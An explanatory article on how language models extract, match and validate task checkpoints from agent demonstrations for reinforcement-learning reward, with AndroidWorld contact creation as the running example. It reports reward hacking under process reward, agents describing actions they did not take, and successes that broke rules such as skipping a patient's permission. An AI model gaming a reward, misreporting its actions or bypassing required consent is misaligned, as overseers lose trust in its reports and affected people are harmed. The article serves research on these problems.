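# Deriving and revising task checkpoints from successful demonstrations with a language model, and validating them

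## What a task checkpoint is and why a model is asked to write it

A task checkpoint is a written description of an intermediate state or step that marks progress on a task. For the task of adding a contact to a phone, "the new-contact form is open" is a checkpoint. Research papers also call checkpoints "milestones" or "subgoals". Developers of AI agents use lists of checkpoints in training, to reward an agent for partial progress on a task it does not finish, and in testing, to find where attempts fail. People can write these lists by hand, but more recently researchers have had language models write them from records of successful attempts and revise them as the agent improves.

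### Agents, trajectories and outcome checks

An agent here is a language model that acts over many steps. On a phone, it receives an instruction and a screenshot, chooses an action such as tapping, swiping or typing, and then receives the next screenshot. It repeats this until it declares the task finished or runs out of steps. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and training changes the policy. A trajectory, or rollout, is the full record of one attempt, with observations and actions in order.

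An outcome check decides whether a finished attempt succeeded. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) has 116 tasks across 20 Android apps. For most tasks, a program inspects the phone's files, databases or settings after the attempt. In one task, the agent must create a contact with a given name and number, which change at random between attempts. The agent gets at most 12 steps, about twice what a person needs, and the program then queries the contacts database.

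Rawles and colleagues made this check ignore the route because most earlier evaluations compared each action with a recorded human demonstration, which is misleading when several routes work. Checking programs can also have faults. Volunteers who tried the AndroidWorld tasks during development found more than 30 bugs, and *MAPLE* (2026), a paper on a later phone agent, reports that the finished checks still occasionally fail a valid alternative workflow. A successful demonstration is a trajectory that passed the outcome check, whether a person, a stronger model or the agent itself produced it, so the model that writes the checkpoint list is never given an unusual route that the check wrongly fails.

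### What a single verdict teaches

An agent's attempt can fail even when most of its actions were correct. Working out which actions deserve the credit or blame for a result is the credit assignment problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on it from January 2024 to July 2026. Agents now take from ten to more than a hundred turns per attempt, and if the only reward comes at the end, a wrong call at turn 3 means that dozens of correct actions after it get the same penalty.

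Much of this work trains agents with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets a reward r. Each attempt's advantage, (r − group mean) / group standard deviation, sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages what the agent did. Under outcome reward, which depends only on the final result, every token the agent produced in an attempt gets the same advantage. If two of eight attempts at the contact task succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. An agent that filled in the whole form but forgot to save gets −0.58 on every action, the same as one that opened the calculator and stopped. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the signal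 also depends on variety within the group. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with GRPO on ALFWorld, a text environment of household chores. The model succeeded on 76.7% of tasks whose best solution takes four steps or fewer, but on only 53.5% of those that need more than seven. Throughout training, 39% to 47% of attempts reached at least one checkpoint but still failed, so they received the same zero reward as attempts that achieved nothing. At the peak, more than 40% of the actions that the agent took from identical states in different attempts had received positive credit in one attempt and negative credit in another.

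Longer tasks are harder under any training method, so the fall from 76.7% to 53.5% does not by itself show that the reward is at fault. The same model reached 92.9% on the long tasks once Wang and colleagues also credited intermediate progress, which is better evidence. The contradictory credit tends to average out over enough attempts, so outcome reward slows learning more than it misdirects it.

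Rewarding only the outcome can work very well with enough attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) trained a reasoning model by rewarding only correct final answers and correct formatting, and the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Training sampled 16 answers to each question, about 5.3 million in total. The agent that Rawles and colleagues tested took 3.9 minutes per phone task on average. At that pace, 5.3 million attempts would take about 40 years on one emulated phone. Faster agents and many emulators running in parallel would reduce that time, but agent developers still have good reason to want more information from each attempt.

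### Denser scores and how agents exploit them

The obvious remedy is process reward, which scores the intermediate steps as well. A language model acting as a judge can decide whether each action helped. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO in which a model scores every step and the method normalizes the scores across the group. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later ones, so good and bad steps in the same attempt can receive different advantages.

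The trouble is reward hacking, in which a policy learns to collect reward without getting better at the task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the model learns to produce steps that look correct to the scorer but are not. *DeepSeek-R1* kept learned reward models out of its reasoning training for this reason, and because retraining such a model takes substantial resources. It had tried process reward early on and dropped it, also because no one could clearly define a step in general reasoning or reliably judge whether a given step was correct, according to the summary in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

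Phone tasks divide into steps more cleanly than mathematical reasoning does, since each action is a step, but judging those steps is still difficult. In *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026) object that process reward often treats a correct action as a useful one. In the contact task, for example, tapping the name field is a correct action, but a judge that approves it every time will reward an agent for tapping the field ten times in a row.

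A checkpoint list sits between the two kinds of reward. It gives several signals per attempt instead of one, but the criteria are written down before scoring starts, and anyone can read them. The training program can reward each checkpoint only once, so the agent can't earn more by repeating the same tap. This doesn't help if the list describes the wrong things. *Self-Credit* (2026) gets more out of a final verdict without a separate list. The agent summarizes its own history as it works and cites the turns it considers critical, and training gives those turns extra weight after comparing successful and failed attempts. However, this leaves no list for a person to inspect.

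### The contact example and three kinds of checkpoint

Creating a contact is short enough to follow in full, and it will serve as the running example. A sensible list for it has five checkpoints:

1. Open the Contacts app.
2. Tap the add button.
3. Enter the name.
4. Enter the number.
5. Save.

There are at least two other ways to do the task. On many Android phones, a user can type a number on the dialler's keypad and create a contact from it, which opens the form with the number already filled in. AndroidWorld also includes functions, separate from the ordinary screen actions, that manage contacts directly, so an agent with access to them doesn't need to use the form. The table compares the three routes with the list and includes an extra row for a step that only the dialler route contains.

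| Step | Contacts app | Dialler | Direct function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the Contacts app | yes | no | no |
| Tap the add button | yes | no | no |
| Enter the name | yes | yes | no, the call supplies it |
| Enter the number | yes | yes, before the name | no, the call supplies it |
| Save | yes | yes | no, the call writes the record |
| Type the number on the keypad | no | yes | no |

A checkpoint is necessary if every successful route passes through it. For an agent that can use only the screen, entering the name, entering the number and saving are necessary. A checkpoint is typical if most successful routes, but not all, pass through it. Opening the Contacts app and tapping the add button are typical, assuming that most attempts go that way. A checkpoint is specific to one strategy if only attempts that follow that strategy pass through it. Typing on the keypad is an example.

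Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions from a formal description of a problem, call necessary checkpoints landmarks. The formal definition comes from *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2011, the online copy of a 2004 journal article). A planning task consists of a set of actions, a set of facts that hold at the start, and a set of goal facts. A fact is a landmark if it is true at some point, including the start and the end, in every sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. In the paper's example, toy block D sits on block C, and the goal requires C to sit on block A. No plan can lift C while D is on top of it, so "nothing is on C" is a landmark, even though the goal doesn't mention it.

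*Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) describes two later extensions of the idea. Action landmarks are actions that every valid plan must contain, and disjunctive landmarks are sets of facts of which at least one must come true in every valid plan. Both help with the contact task. Once the direct function is available, pressing Save is no longer an action landmark. A record with the right name and number must still exist at the end, and one step earlier, either the completed form or the function call must be ready to produce it.

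Whether a checkpoint is necessary therefore depends on the goal and on what the agent can do. AndroidWorld has a sister task in which the agent must fill in the same form but not save it, so an agent that reaches the fifth checkpoint on the list, which the original task requires, fails the sister task. The wording of a checkpoint matters too. "The form contains the number" holds on both screen routes, while "type the number into the phone field" fails an agent that came through the dialler. Putting the list in a fixed order also implies that the checkpoints must be reached in that order. An agent using the screen has to open the form before it can enter a name there, but the task doesn't require the name to come before the number, and the dialler route enters the number first. Hoffmann and colleagues distinguish "necessary" orders, which every plan obeys, from "reasonable" orders, which only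 tend to save effort.

Computing the landmarks with a program is hard even with a complete formal description of the task. Deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. Planners therefore use approximations; *The LAMA Planner* (2014) adapts those of Hoffmann and colleagues for its landmark orderings. Ordinary phone apps don't come with a formal description at all. But developers do have trajectories, and language models can read these and contain some knowledge of how phones work, so a model is asked to write the list.

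### What one demonstration cannot show

The first column of the table reads "yes" for all five checkpoints, so that column alone can't separate the necessary ones from the typical ones. If the demonstration had gone through the dialler, the keypad step would look just as important as saving. A landmark has to occur on every successful route, and a single trajectory can't establish that because it shows only one route.

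A single successful demonstration that skips a checkpoint proves that the checkpoint is unnecessary, but no number of successes that include it can prove that it is necessary. Suppose one successful attempt in ten skips the Contacts app. The chance that eight independent successes all use the app is 0.9 to the eighth power, or 43%, and with twenty successes it is still 12%. Real attempts are often not independent, because they come from the same policy. If that policy always opens the Contacts app, even a thousand demonstrations will not include a counterexample.

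The model that writes and revises the list, called the writer model, can partly make up for this with general knowledge about phones. It may well classify a stray scroll as incidental and saving as required, but the demonstration does not confirm this. A mistake harms training. For example, if the list treats opening the Contacts app as required, an agent that finds the dialler route passes the outcome check but still loses checkpoint reward.

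For this reason the list has to be open to correction, and the work becomes a loop. ADMIRE, the system of Zheng and colleagues, implements it most directly. The loop has five steps:

1. Extract: the writer model reads a successful demonstration and writes an ordered list of checkpoints.
2. Detect: as new attempts come in, a procedure called the matcher decides whether each step has reached a checkpoint.
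3. Reward: the training program turns the checkpoints reached into process reward and combines it with the outcome reward.
4. Revise: when a new success shows a better route, the writer model replaces the list with a new version.
5. Validate: the developers test whether the current list still describes the task, using held-out trajectories, which are attempts that played no part in writing the list or training the agent. Without them, a list that has merely copied the policy's habits would look as good as one that had found the landmarks.

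## Extracting checkpoints from successful attempts

The training program first chooses a successful demonstration. The writer model then removes redundant steps, replaces details specific to that attempt with placeholders, and outputs the remaining steps as an ordered list.

### From twelve steps to five checkpoints

The contact task allows twelve steps, and an inefficient agent may use them all. The attempt below is invented, but the contact's name, Sofia Lopez, comes from a case study by Zheng and colleagues.

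| Step | Action | What the writer model should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swipe up on the home screen | Drop it |
| 2 | Open the Contacts app | Keep: "Open the Contacts app" |
| 3 | Scroll down the list of contacts | Drop it |
| 4 | Scroll back up | Drop it |
| 5 | Tap the add button | Keep: "Tap the add button" |
| 6 | Tap the first-name field | Merge with step 7 |
| 7 | Type "Sofia" | Keep: "Enter NAME" |
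| 8 | Type "Lopez" in the last-name field | Merge with step 7 |
| 9 | Tap the company field by mistake | Drop it |
| 10 | Type the number in the phone field | Keep: "Enter NUMBER" |
| 11 | Tap Save | Keep: "Save" |
| 12 | Declare the task finished | Drop it |

The writer model can make some of these decisions from the record alone. Steps 3 and 4 cancel each other out, and step 9 leaves the form unchanged. Step 2 is harder because nothing in this attempt shows that the dialler offers another way in, so the model keeps it.

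The placeholders keep the list usable when the name and number change, but they remove information. "Enter NAME" doesn't specify which name, so an agent that types the wrong one may still get credit for the checkpoint, and only the outcome check will detect the mistake.

All five checkpoints describe actions. This suits Zheng and colleagues' matcher, which compares each checkpoint with a description of what the agent just did. *Trace2World* (2026), which rebuilds app environments from recorded use, uses checkpoints that describe states instead. Its checkpoints are completed subgoals, and a different route passes if it produces the same state.

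### How ADMIRE writes its first list

In ADMIRE, Zheng and colleagues trained the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that reads text and images. OpenAI's GPT-4o served as the writer model. In each round of training, they drew four AndroidWorld tasks and ran eight attempts at each on 32 emulated phones, with a limit of 20 steps per attempt.

In slightly simplified notation, the first list for a task is:

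M₀ = Φ(τ, G, P) = [m₁, m₂, …, m_K]

Here G is the instruction, τ is one successful trajectory from the current round, P is the prompt, and Φ is GPT-4o. The output is an ordered list of K checkpoints. When several of the eight attempts succeed, the published algorithm selects a "superior" one but gives no rule for ranking them. Choosing a short one leaves less to strip out, but it may be short because the agent got lucky.

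GPT-4o receives the task name and goal, the agent's actions described in order, and the matching screenshots. Its instructions are strict:

- Include only steps that are absolutely necessary to reach the goal.
- Make each checkpoint a logically distinct stage, short and without overlap.
- Keep the important action words unchanged.
- Replace names, dates, files, paths and similar details with placeholders.
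- Return a machine-readable list with no numbering, explanation or comment.

Asking for necessary steps amounts to asking for landmarks, and a single attempt isn't enough to identify those. Banning explanation keeps the output easy for a program to read, but a person inspecting the list can't see why GPT-4o kept one step and dropped another.

After training, the 7-billion-parameter agent solved 44.0% of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, compared with 32.8% before this training and 39.7% when Zheng and colleagues trained the same model on outcome reward alone. The gap between the two trained versions is five tasks. That difference reflects the whole loop, including detection, reward and revision, so it is weak evidence about the quality of the first drafts.

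### Tasks with no success to extract from

ADMIRE can't write a list for a task until some attempt succeeds. Zheng and colleagues found that the share of tasks with at least one success reached 83.8% by epoch 100, 89.7% by epoch 200 and 92.7% at the end of training. These figures are far above the agent's success rate because a task counts after one success at any point in training.

At the end, about one task in fourteen still had no checkpoint list. These are the tasks where the agent most needs partial credit, because every attempt has failed and outcome reward gives it nothing to learn from. Without a list, ADMIRE can't give checkpoint rewards on them either.

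The agent may still succeed by practising on other tasks. The rise from 83.8% to 92.7% fits this, but it doesn't show that checkpoints caused it, because an agent trained on outcome reward alone would also solve more tasks over time.

Faulty outcome checks may account for some of the missing successes. *ScopeAct* (2026), a paper on another phone agent, identifies five AndroidWorld task templates in which the official check rejects valid results. In two of them, the agent must set the screen to maximum brightness. The check requires an internal value of 255, but the settings screen shows 100% for any value from 249 up. Correcting all five checks changed at most 12 of 348 outcomes for any method. *MAPLE* lists 13 tasks with faulty checks, unstable emulators or nearly unworkable designs. In the two map tasks on that list, the app's search can't find small places, so the agent has to pan across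 a world map until it runs out of steps.

Even these tasks can be solved. In *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026), a system of several cooperating agents reached 100% on AndroidWorld under the unmodified official check. A developer could therefore take the first successful attempt at a task from a stronger system instead of waiting for the agent in training to produce one.

### One success or several

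ADMIRE starts from one success, so it can reward checkpoints as early as possible, but the writer model has to guess which steps are incidental. With several successes, a program can compare them and keep what they share.

*ProgRM* (2025) does this without asking a language model to write anything. Its method relies on the longest common subsequence of two attempts, which is the longest series of steps that occurs in both in the same order, with other steps allowed in between. The procedure runs as follows:

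1. Collect all successful attempts at a task.
2. Measure the similarity of each pair as the length of their longest common subsequence divided by the length of the shorter attempt.
3. Put attempts whose similarity exceeds a threshold into the same group, on the assumption that they follow the same strategy.
4. Extract the common subsequence of each group and store it as a "recipe".
5. For any attempt, including a failed one, find the recipe it completes most fully. The steps that match it are the key steps, which play the part of checkpoints.

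When an attempt reaches the third of a recipe's five key steps, it gets a progress label of 3/5, and its later steps keep that label until it reaches the next key step. A separate model trained on these labels estimates progress, and the agent's reward is the increase in that estimate from one step to the next. Matching is partly flexible, so two slightly different pieces of typed text can count as the same step.

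Several attempts through the Contacts app would yield exactly the five-step list, since stray scrolls and mistaken taps rarely recur in the same place. But suppose one attempt opens Contacts, taps add, enters the name, enters the number and saves, while another uses the dialler and enters the number, taps "create contact", enters the name and saves. Because the name and number come in opposite orders, the longest common subsequence has only two steps, either "enter the name, save" or "enter the number, save". Comparing the two attempts without grouping would therefore produce a recipe that omits a necessary step. Their similarity is 2/4, or 0.5, so grouping prevents this mistake only if the threshold is higher than 0.5, in which case the routes are stored as two recipes.

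The *ProgRM* experiments used 577 tasks in the Android app of WikiHow, a site of how-to articles. The benchmark already had intermediate rewards, so the discovered key steps could be compared directly with known ones. Of 150 test tasks, agents trained with the discovered key steps completed 89 (59.33%), those trained with a learned outcome model completed 88 (58.67%), and those trained with the benchmark's own checkpoints completed 93 (62.00%). Training with key steps found by comparing successful attempts therefore gained only one task over training with the outcome model.

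The errors in the progress estimates are more informative. Measured against the benchmark's key steps, the model trained on discovered steps had an average error of 0.126 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the model trained on the benchmark's steps had an average error of 0.036. The model trained on discovered steps also wrongly predicted success in 7.33% of cases, compared with 1.33% for the model trained on the benchmark's steps and 22.00% for the outcome model. Some errors came from near misses, such as giving an article a thumbs-down when the instruction asked for a thumbs-up. Successful action sequences clearly contain useful information about progress, but the steps discovered from them don't fully recover the checkpoints that the benchmark's designers knew about.

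The method also needs several successes per task, so it cannot be used for a task the agent has solved only once. The *ProgRM* experiments drew on 7,725 trajectories gathered before reinforcement learning began. Among other training methods, MileGPO discovers checkpoints statistically, and MiRA has a model generate subgoals.

### Expert demonstrations and rewritten failures

When an agent has not yet succeeded at a task, another option is to extract checkpoints from someone else's successful attempts. *HIPLAN* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collected 577 successful expert demonstrations, 500 from ALFWorld and 77 from WebShop, a simulated online shop. GPT-4o divided each demonstration into consecutive segments and wrote a checkpoint for each segment. The resulting library has 3,330 entries, each storing a checkpoint and the actions that achieved it.

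HiPlan uses the library to guide an agent that is already trained. For a new task, it retrieves the two most similar demonstrations, and a language model adapts their checkpoints into a plan. At every step, HiPlan also retrieves segments for two similar checkpoints and turns them into a hint about what to do next.

With the open model LLaMA-3.3-70B, HiPlan succeeded on 94% of 134 ALFWorld tasks, against 79% for the best alternative, which retrieved individual steps from demonstrations. With a second model, Mixtral, the gap was smaller, at 82% to 78%. On WebShop, HiPlan reached 40% with LLaMA and 36% with Mixtral, against 14% and 24% for the best alternatives. The checkpoint plan alone brought only a modest gain. Adding the hints raised success by a further 11 to 32 percentage points on ALFWorld and 9 to 11 on WebShop. Much of the benefit therefore came from the stored actions that accompanied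 each checkpoint.

Expert demonstrations can provide a checkpoint list before the agent has solved anything, but someone has to supply them, and an expert's route may not suit a weaker agent. In a related test, Zheng and colleagues trained their 3-billion-parameter agent with fixed lists taken from the larger agent's training. It reached 27.6% on AndroidWorld, compared with 31.0% when it used lists from its own successes. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the lists came from, because the agent's own lists also kept changing during training.

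Failed attempts are a third source. *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) extends hindsight experience replay, an older technique that treats a failed attempt at one goal as a successful attempt at whatever the agent did achieve. In the paper's system, ECHO, a language model summarizes the attempt, lists other goals the agent could have achieved in the same surroundings, and writes a short workflow for each. If the memory already holds a workflow for that goal, ECHO keeps the shorter of the two.

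In one example, the agent had to pick up a grey key in a small grid world and failed. It had passed a grey star on the way, so ECHO wrote a three-step workflow for getting it. The agent can then follow this workflow if a later task is to pick up the star.

Similarly, in the contact task, an agent that fills in the form but never saves it has failed, but it has done exactly what a related AndroidWorld task requires. A writer model could extract the first four checkpoints from this failed attempt, and a developer could confirm them by running the related task's outcome check.

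ECHO doesn't have such a check for most of its rewritten workflows, so Hu and colleagues tested 40 of them by giving them to the agent as instructions. The agent reached the goal in 34 cases. In four of the six failures, it strayed from the instructions, and in the other two, the workflow contained an impossible step. Across the grid-world tests, ECHO earned 80% more reward on average than a standard agent with no memory of earlier attempts and 42% more than the next-best method.

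ECHO's advantage did not carry over fully to a second test, in which agents answered questions by messaging simulated colleagues. Reflexion, in which the model writes general advice to itself, was the most accurate method there, although ECHO needed about 1.6 fewer messages per question than the standard agent. Working out which colleague knows the answer is much harder to turn into a reliable plan than spotting a star on the way to a key.

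The preference for shorter workflows also calls for caution when extracting checkpoints. It removes wasted steps, but it would equally favour a checkpoint list for the contact task that omits saving the contact. Hu and colleagues say that overly short workflows were very rare in their experience, partly because the model can decline to propose a goal, and they list a better update rule as future work.

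### Errors in the first draft

Zheng and colleagues wrote a five-point scale for people to rate ADMIRE's lists, and its lower grades describe what can go wrong. The raters saw the lists saved at the end of training, so their mostly favourable scores don't show how often first drafts contain errors. Four kinds of error matter most.

If the writer model keeps an incidental step such as "Scroll down the list of contacts" as a checkpoint, an agent that goes straight to the add button misses it. In ADMIRE, an agent must reach the checkpoints in order, so missing one blocks credit for all those after it.

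A writer model may leave a necessary step out of the checkpoints, such as saving a form, because saving seems like a formality once the form is filled in. An agent that fills in the form without saving it would then pass every checkpoint and still fail the task.

**Wrong granularity.** "Create the contact" as a single checkpoint adds nothing to the outcome check, while a checkpoint for every tap rewards one particular way of using the form. Granularity can vary even under a single extraction method. The checkpoints in HiPlan's library cover an average of 1.78 actions in ALFWorld but only 1.11 in WebShop, where the checkpoint list is nearly a copy of the action list. That does little harm in a library of examples, but a reward built on such a list would come close to making the agent imitate the demonstration.

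**Invented interface elements.** The writer model may add "Confirm in the pop-up window" because many apps have such a window, even when the app in question doesn't. The lowest grade on the scale covers these inventions, steps in reversed order, and instructions that work against the goal, such as clicking "Delete" when the agent should save.

A misleading record of an attempt can also cause errors. An action description may state what the agent intended rather than what happened. In one example from a prompt that Zheng and colleagues wrote for a separate judge, an agent describes tapping "Add" when the tap landed on "Delete". Screenshots let the writer model detect this mismatch. Messages from the environment can also be misleading. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found that MedAgentBench, a test environment for medical agents, reports that a request "executed successfully"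 without saving any data. A writer model that relied on this message would count an action with no effect as progress.

### Successes that should not have counted

Errors in the success label also carry over into the extracted checkpoints. An outcome check can pass an attempt that did not achieve the goal, and an attempt that did achieve it can have done so by luck or by breaking a rule.

False passes are well documented in agent benchmarks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) assessed ten popular benchmarks and found flaws in the outcome checks of seven. It also found that an agent that returned only empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because some requests there are deliberately impossible and the correct result is that nothing changes. A writer model would have no steps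 to extract from such an attempt. In robotics, *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) reports 61 verified defects in the checks of three benchmarks. Some defects cause good attempts to be rejected, while others let failed attempts pass. For example, one benchmark credits the robot with placing an object as soon as it issues the command to open its gripper, even if the gripper still holds the object.

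Programs that inspect the state of a computer have a better record. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a manual audit of every attempt passed by the test scripts of OSWorld-Verified, a desktop benchmark. The audit found no false passes, although the scripts rejected some valid attempts. The known faults in AndroidWorld's checks also tend to make them reject valid attempts. ADMIRE is therefore more likely to miss a first success than to accept a false one.

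Developers who lack such a program often ask a model to judge success, which is riskier. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an AndroidWorld task in which the agent had to add a line at the top of a note. The agent put the line below the existing text, but two model-based judges passed the attempt. A checkpoint list extracted from that attempt could easily omit the requirement that the line go at the top. In *MobileGym*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026) reviewed 118 attempts on a real phone by hand and found that a model judge had got 12 of them wrong. A second model also made 12 errors, partly on different attempts. Human labels can be wrong too. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 attempts labeled as successes in a web-agent benchmark and found that eight were failures.

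A small rate of false passes can do disproportionate harm on hard tasks. Suppose a check wrongly passes one in a hundred failed attempts. If the agent truly succeeds in 60% of its attempts, fewer than 1% of its passes are false, but if it truly succeeds in only 1%, about half are false. The first pass on a difficult task is therefore the most likely to be false, and ADMIRE uses that pass to write its list of checkpoints.

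Lucky successes reach the goal by a poor route. In software tasks, *AgentLens* (2026) classifies between 0.5% and 23.2% of successful attempts as lucky, depending on the model. In one of the two most common types, the agent reached a working fix through repeated, poorly connected tries. A good writer model can remove much of this trial and error, but it can't restore a step that the agent skipped, such as testing the fix.

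Checkpoints extracted from successes that broke rules can have similar gaps. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of medical patients. Of 921 attempts that achieved every required outcome, 254 broke at least one procedural rule, and 164 of those lacked a necessary permission. If a writer model extracted checkpoints from one of those 164, "obtain the patient's permission" would probably be absent, and training would reward agents for going ahead without it. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) found a much higher rate of violations, 78%, among one Mistral model's successes on airline tasks. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) explains that outcome checks miss such violations because the final database and the agent's final message do not show whether the agent asked for confirmation first.

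The comparable problem on a phone is a side effect. For example, an agent might save a misspelled contact, then create the correct one without deleting the first. A check for only the correct record would pass this attempt. Wu and colleagues found similar unexpected changes in 4.7% to 14.5% of episodes across nine agents. They compared the entire state of a simulated phone before and after each attempt, which AndroidWorld's checks don't do.

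Developers can test an outcome check before they extract anything from the attempts it passes. *Trace2World* requires a set of probes with known answers, and several of them carry over to the contact task. An untouched phone, a record with the wrong number, and a completed form that the agent hasn't saved should all fail, while a correct record created through the dialler should pass. Adding the whole-state comparison that Wu and colleagues use would also expose the misspelled duplicate, but neither test would reveal that an agent had skipped a required confirmation. To catch that, someone has to write the rule down and check the trajectory against it.

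## Detecting that a checkpoint has been reached

Once a task has a checkpoint list, the matcher must check at every step of every new attempt whether the agent has just reached a checkpoint. In ADMIRE, that can mean 640 checks per round of training.

Developers use three kinds of matcher. An embedding matcher, which ADMIRE uses, converts the checkpoint and a description of the agent's action into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. A language-model judge reads the checkpoint and some record of the step, then answers yes or no. *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge in MiRA, its method for web tasks. A state test is a program that inspects the environment, as most of AndroidWorld's outcome checks do. BEACON, the method that produced the ALFWorld results of Wang and colleagues,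 relies on state changes that the environment makes visible.

### ADMIRE's similarity rule and pointer

Zheng and colleagues use Sentence-BERT, an existing model that converts a sentence into a vector, or list of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity between the description of the action at step t, written aₜ, and a checkpoint mₖ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

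s(aₜ, mₖ) = ψ(aₜ) · ψ(mₖ) / (‖ψ(aₜ)‖ ‖ψ(mₖ)‖)

Here ψ is Sentence-BERT. A similarity of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and a similarity near 0 means that the sentences have little in common. A step matches if its similarity exceeds 0.75, and that similarity becomes the step's raw credit. Two agents that do the same thing can therefore earn slightly different credit because of phrasing.

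ADMIRE compares each step only with the next checkpoint the agent has not yet reached, which a pointer tracks. In the twelve-step contact attempt, the pointer starts at "Open the Contacts app". The swipe at step 1 should fall below the threshold, and opening the app at step 2 should match and move the pointer to "Tap the add button". If the description of step 6, tapping the first-name field, is similar enough to "Enter NAME", the agent gets credit one step early. The pointer then moves on, and typing the name receives no credit.

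The published pseudocode mishandles the last checkpoint. After the agent reaches it, the pointer stays there instead of moving on. If implemented as written, an agent that taps Save twice can match a final "Save" checkpoint twice, so the count of reached checkpoints can exceed the length of the list. Stopping the matcher once the list is complete would fix this.

### Embeddings against a judge

To choose the threshold, Zheng and colleagues hand-labelled 500 pairs of checkpoints and action descriptions, of which 254 matched and 246 didn't. The embedding matcher's accuracy rose and then fell as the threshold increased, peaking at 81.3% with a threshold of 0.75. GPT-4o, judging the same pairs, reached 85.39% but took about 780 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for the embedding matcher.

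On 500 pairs, the difference in accuracy is about 20 decisions. The embedding figure is also slightly inflated, because Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold on the same pairs they used to measure accuracy. At the measured speeds, a full round of 640 steps would take the embedding matcher about 14 seconds and the judge about 17 minutes if it handled one pair at a time. Running requests in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current judge would probably be more accurate and cheaper, so the case for embeddings is weaker now than these figures suggest.

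A single accuracy figure also doesn't separate false matches from missed ones. Suppose the embedding matcher wrongly accepts non-matching steps at its overall error rate of 18.7%. It would then accept, on average, more than one of the seven steps in the contact attempt that aren't checkpoints. The pointer limits these errors by allowing only one checkpoint to match at a time, but Zheng and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the matcher and pointer together.

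*Lookahead Tree-Based Rollouts for Enhanced Trajectory-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared four similarity measures for finding redundant lines of reasoning, and embeddings gave the worst results. It suggests that this is because embedding models usually learn to separate topics rather than make fine logical distinctions. Phone actions are a different setting but pose a similar problem, since "Tap Save" and "Tap Cancel" concern the same form and have opposite results.

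Zheng and colleagues also timed 150 epochs of training under each kind of reward.

| Reward | Seconds per epoch | Hours for 150 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 167 | 7.0 |
| ADMIRE | 188 | 7.8 |
| Process reward from a GPT-4o judge | 388 | 16.2 |

ADMIRE took about 13% more time than outcome reward, while process reward took more than twice as long as outcome reward. The judge in the last row used screenshots from before and after each action to decide whether the step was helpful. A judge that only compares two sentences, as in the matching test, might add less time. Zheng and colleagues report no training run with such a judge, so it remains unclear whether its extra four points of accuracy would produce a better agent.

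### An action's description and its effect

In the matching test, the judge and the embedding matcher both used only two sentences, the checkpoint and the action description, so neither could determine whether the action had worked.

An agent's description of its step may not match what it did. *Say One Thing, Do Another?* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the stated reasoning of three phone agents with their actions and found many steps where the reasoning implied the correct action but the agent did something else. This was more common than a correct action with mistaken reasoning, and it persisted in the largest models tested. Some of these mismatches may have been harmless, because the test counted an action as correct only if it equaled a recorded one in every detail. Still, a matcher that relies on an agent's account of its own step will sometimes reward a tap that the agent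 described but did not make.

Even an accurate description of an action doesn't show whether it succeeded. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows two attempts at an ALFWorld task in which the agent must cool a mug in the fridge and put it on the coffee machine. One agent walks to the fridge, issues the command "cool mug 1 with fridge 1", and finishes the task in seven steps. The other issues the same command while standing somewhere else. The environment returns "Nothing happens", and the agent repeats the command until it runs out of steps.

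If the checkpoint is "Cool the mug", a matcher that reads only the command gets identical input in both cases. It therefore returns the same result for both, whatever its threshold, and one of those results is wrong.

### Testing the state instead

Ye and colleagues detect checkpoints without embeddings or a judge. They wanted to measure how thoroughly an agent explores an unfamiliar environment, so their checkpoints mark discoveries rather than progress on a particular task. A program goes through the states that the environment's engine can reach, extracts their locations, objects and possible actions, then removes duplicates and irrelevant entries.

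Detection uses fixed rules on the text that the environment returns:

- A location counts when the agent receives its description.
- An object counts when it appears in an observation after the agent has interacted with or examined something.
- An action counts only when the agent carries it out successfully.

The score is the share of checkpoints covered, in any order. The same trajectory always gets the same score, and the second agent's attempts to cool the mug add nothing to it. But the method depends on the environment reporting results accurately. A rule that looked for the words "executed successfully" would wrongly count a checkpoint as reached when MedAgentBench returned that message falsely. Querying the stored data directly avoids this problem.

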